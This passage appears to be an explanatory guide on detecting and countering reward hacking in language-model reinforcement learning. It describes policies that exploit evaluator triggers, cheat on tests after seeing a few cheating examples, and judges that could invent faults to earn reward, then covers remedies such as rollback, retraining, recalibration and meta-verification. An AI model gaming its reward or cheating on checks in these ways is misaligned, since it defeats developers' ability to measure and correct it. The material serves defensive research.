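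When developers choose the checkpoint with the best audit result, that result tends to overstate the checkpoint's quality. Suppose ten checkpoints are all 80% correct and developers label 400 outputs from each. Each estimate has a standard error of two percentage points, so the highest of the ten estimates will be about 83% on average. The chosen checkpoint needs a fresh audit before anyone relies on its score.

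Resuming with the same evaluator will probably lead back to the same problem. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers alternated a faulty reward with a fully reliable one. Using the reliable reward every ten steps turned stalled runs into slow ones, but it had to be used every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

The checkpoint should also come from before the trick became established. In another experiment, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated on the tests. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

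### Labelling new outputs and retraining the evaluator

When an evaluator misjudges a kind of output it has never seen, new labels address the cause, which reweighting old comparisons can't do. But collecting new labels is costly and time-consuming, according to Ackermann and colleagues.

Gupta and Joshi tested retraining directly on a model judge that approved certain meaningless responses. They fine-tuned the judge on triggers they had found. Over ten runs, the average number of false approvals during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time. Developers should therefore expect to repeat the process and search for new triggers before resuming training.

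The newly labelled examples need to include correct outputs with the suspicious feature. If every labelled example with a confident opening is wrong, the evaluator may learn to reject confident answers, including correct ones. Labelling a random sample of current outputs also helps reveal mistakes nobody was looking for.

Faulty rules are often cheaper to repair than models. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for \$3.60. When a rule rejects too many correct answers, a small model can recheck only the rejections. One such model improved the policy's performance by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, but the model's false positive rate is unknown.

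### Recalibrating on about a hundred hard examples

Recalibration changes an evaluator's stated probabilities without retraining it. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose it for their decision model, which became overconfident on problems that the policy usually failed. On those problems, correct answers scored only 0.32 higher on average than wrong ones, whereas the difference would have been 1 with an answer key. They suggest refitting the two calibration constants on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but have not tested this in training. On a fixed set of programming answers, refitting with 100 labels cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

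Lower calibration error does not always mean a stronger training signal. The judge in the earlier example gave every output a probability of either 89% or 18%, and its average probability was 50 points higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. When only a fifth of outputs are correct, calibration changes the two values to 67% and 5%, which makes the probabilities more accurate but reduces that difference, the reward margin, to 43 points.

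Refitting doesn't normally change the order of the scores either, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a correct one will still score higher. Recalibration is useful when developers act on the probabilities themselves, for example by sending outputs below 90% to a person. A hundred labels is also a small sample. If 17% of answers are correct, as in the hard run, a random hundred will contain only about 17 correct ones.

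### More help for evaluators, or outputs that are easier to check

Longer inspections are worth paying for if they lead evaluators to reverse many of their approvals. Tripling the time per output roughly triples the cost, so developers may want to reserve long inspections for hard problems or high-scoring outputs. Model-written critiques can also help, though those in McAleese and colleagues' experiment included invented bugs. Neither method helps if the necessary evidence is missing, as with the installation log that looks the same whether CUDA is absent or broken.

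Another option is to require a second approval. For an evaluator with a false positive rate of 48% and a false negative rate of 15%, a second check with the same rates and independent errors would lower the false positive rate to 23% and raise the false negative rate to 28%. The margin would rise from 0.37 to 0.49, but this gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes.

When evaluators struggle because the outputs are hard to follow, developers can reward outputs that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner and colleagues' version of this restored human accuracy, but the policy's problem-solving improved only half as much. The method also requires a new training run, so it suits the next model better than one already near release.

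### Strengthening a judge as the policy improves

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained a judge while a policy learned to write mathematical proofs. A proof has no final answer to check against a key, and errors get harder to find as the policy improves. The judge lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

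Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, and the judge earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. The judge could therefore earn reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. After they added its verdicts to the reward, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced those quality figures, so they aren't independent evidence of improvement.

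The judge then served as the reward for the policy. As the policy produced proofs that the judge could misjudge in a single attempt, the researchers gave human labellers several of the judge's analyses to review. Later they automated the labelling:

1. The judge analyses each new proof $n$ times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault $m$ times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
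3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the label is 1. The researchers discard any remaining proof or send it to experts.

Suppose the judge finds a proof's only flaw in 20% of attempts, the meta-verifier always confirms it, and developers choose $n = 16$ and $k = 2$. If the attempts are independent, the process labels the proof as flawed 86% of the time, sets it aside 11% of the time and wrongly labels it correct 3% of the time. A single attempt would miss the flaw 80% of the time, so the extra computation produces labels the judge can learn from.

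However, if the judge can never detect a certain kind of flaw, every attempt misses it, and the flawed proof gets a label of 1. Retraining then teaches the judge to approve proofs with that flaw. The risk is greater because the policy starts each round from the judge's weights, so the two may miss the same flaws.

An independent check is therefore very important. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues say quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no figures. Their own experts graded the policy's highest-scoring competition proofs, awarding full marks on 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. On 91 in-house problems, the final judge was the only grader.

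The expert grades are good evidence that the method produced a strong policy. They are weaker evidence about the judge's accuracy, because they cover a small number of proofs selected after extensive search. Successful proofs passed all 64 of the judge's checks, but the judge's false positive rate depends on how many flawed proofs would also pass. Developers who copy this approach should have experts grade a random sample of the automatically labelled proofs in every round, including proofs labelled 1.

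### Matching the response to the pattern

An audit usually shows a combination of changes, and developers may need more than one response. These are reasonable first steps:

| Measured pattern | First response | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates rise slightly, correctness keeps improving, and wrong approvals share no obvious feature | Continue training and keep auditing | Slower learning, and a trigger may appear later |
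| Wrong approvals share a feature that is spreading | Stop, return to a checkpoint from before it spread, and retrain or repair the evaluator before resuming | New labels, and other triggers may remain |
| Approval rises while correctness falls | Stop and audit earlier checkpoints for the best one to keep | Discarded training and a fresh audit |
| The reward margin is close to zero or negative | Stop using this evaluator for training | A replacement needs its own test on current outputs |
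| The false positive rate rises overall but not within difficulty groups | Spend more inspection time on hard problems | Higher cost per hard problem |
| Longer inspection reverses many approvals | Give evaluators more time, tools or critiques | Higher cost per verdict, and false criticisms |
| Longer inspection changes little, but specialists find errors | Use specialists or give evaluators the missing evidence | Scarce expertise |
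| Calibration worsens while error rates within difficulty groups stay level | Refit the probabilities on about a hundred current examples | Ranking errors remain |
| A rule rejects more correct answers | Repair the rule or recheck its rejections | The second checker may approve wrong answers |
| People judge tangled outputs less accurately, even when most are correct | Stop training earlier or reward outputs that are easier to check | Lower task performance |
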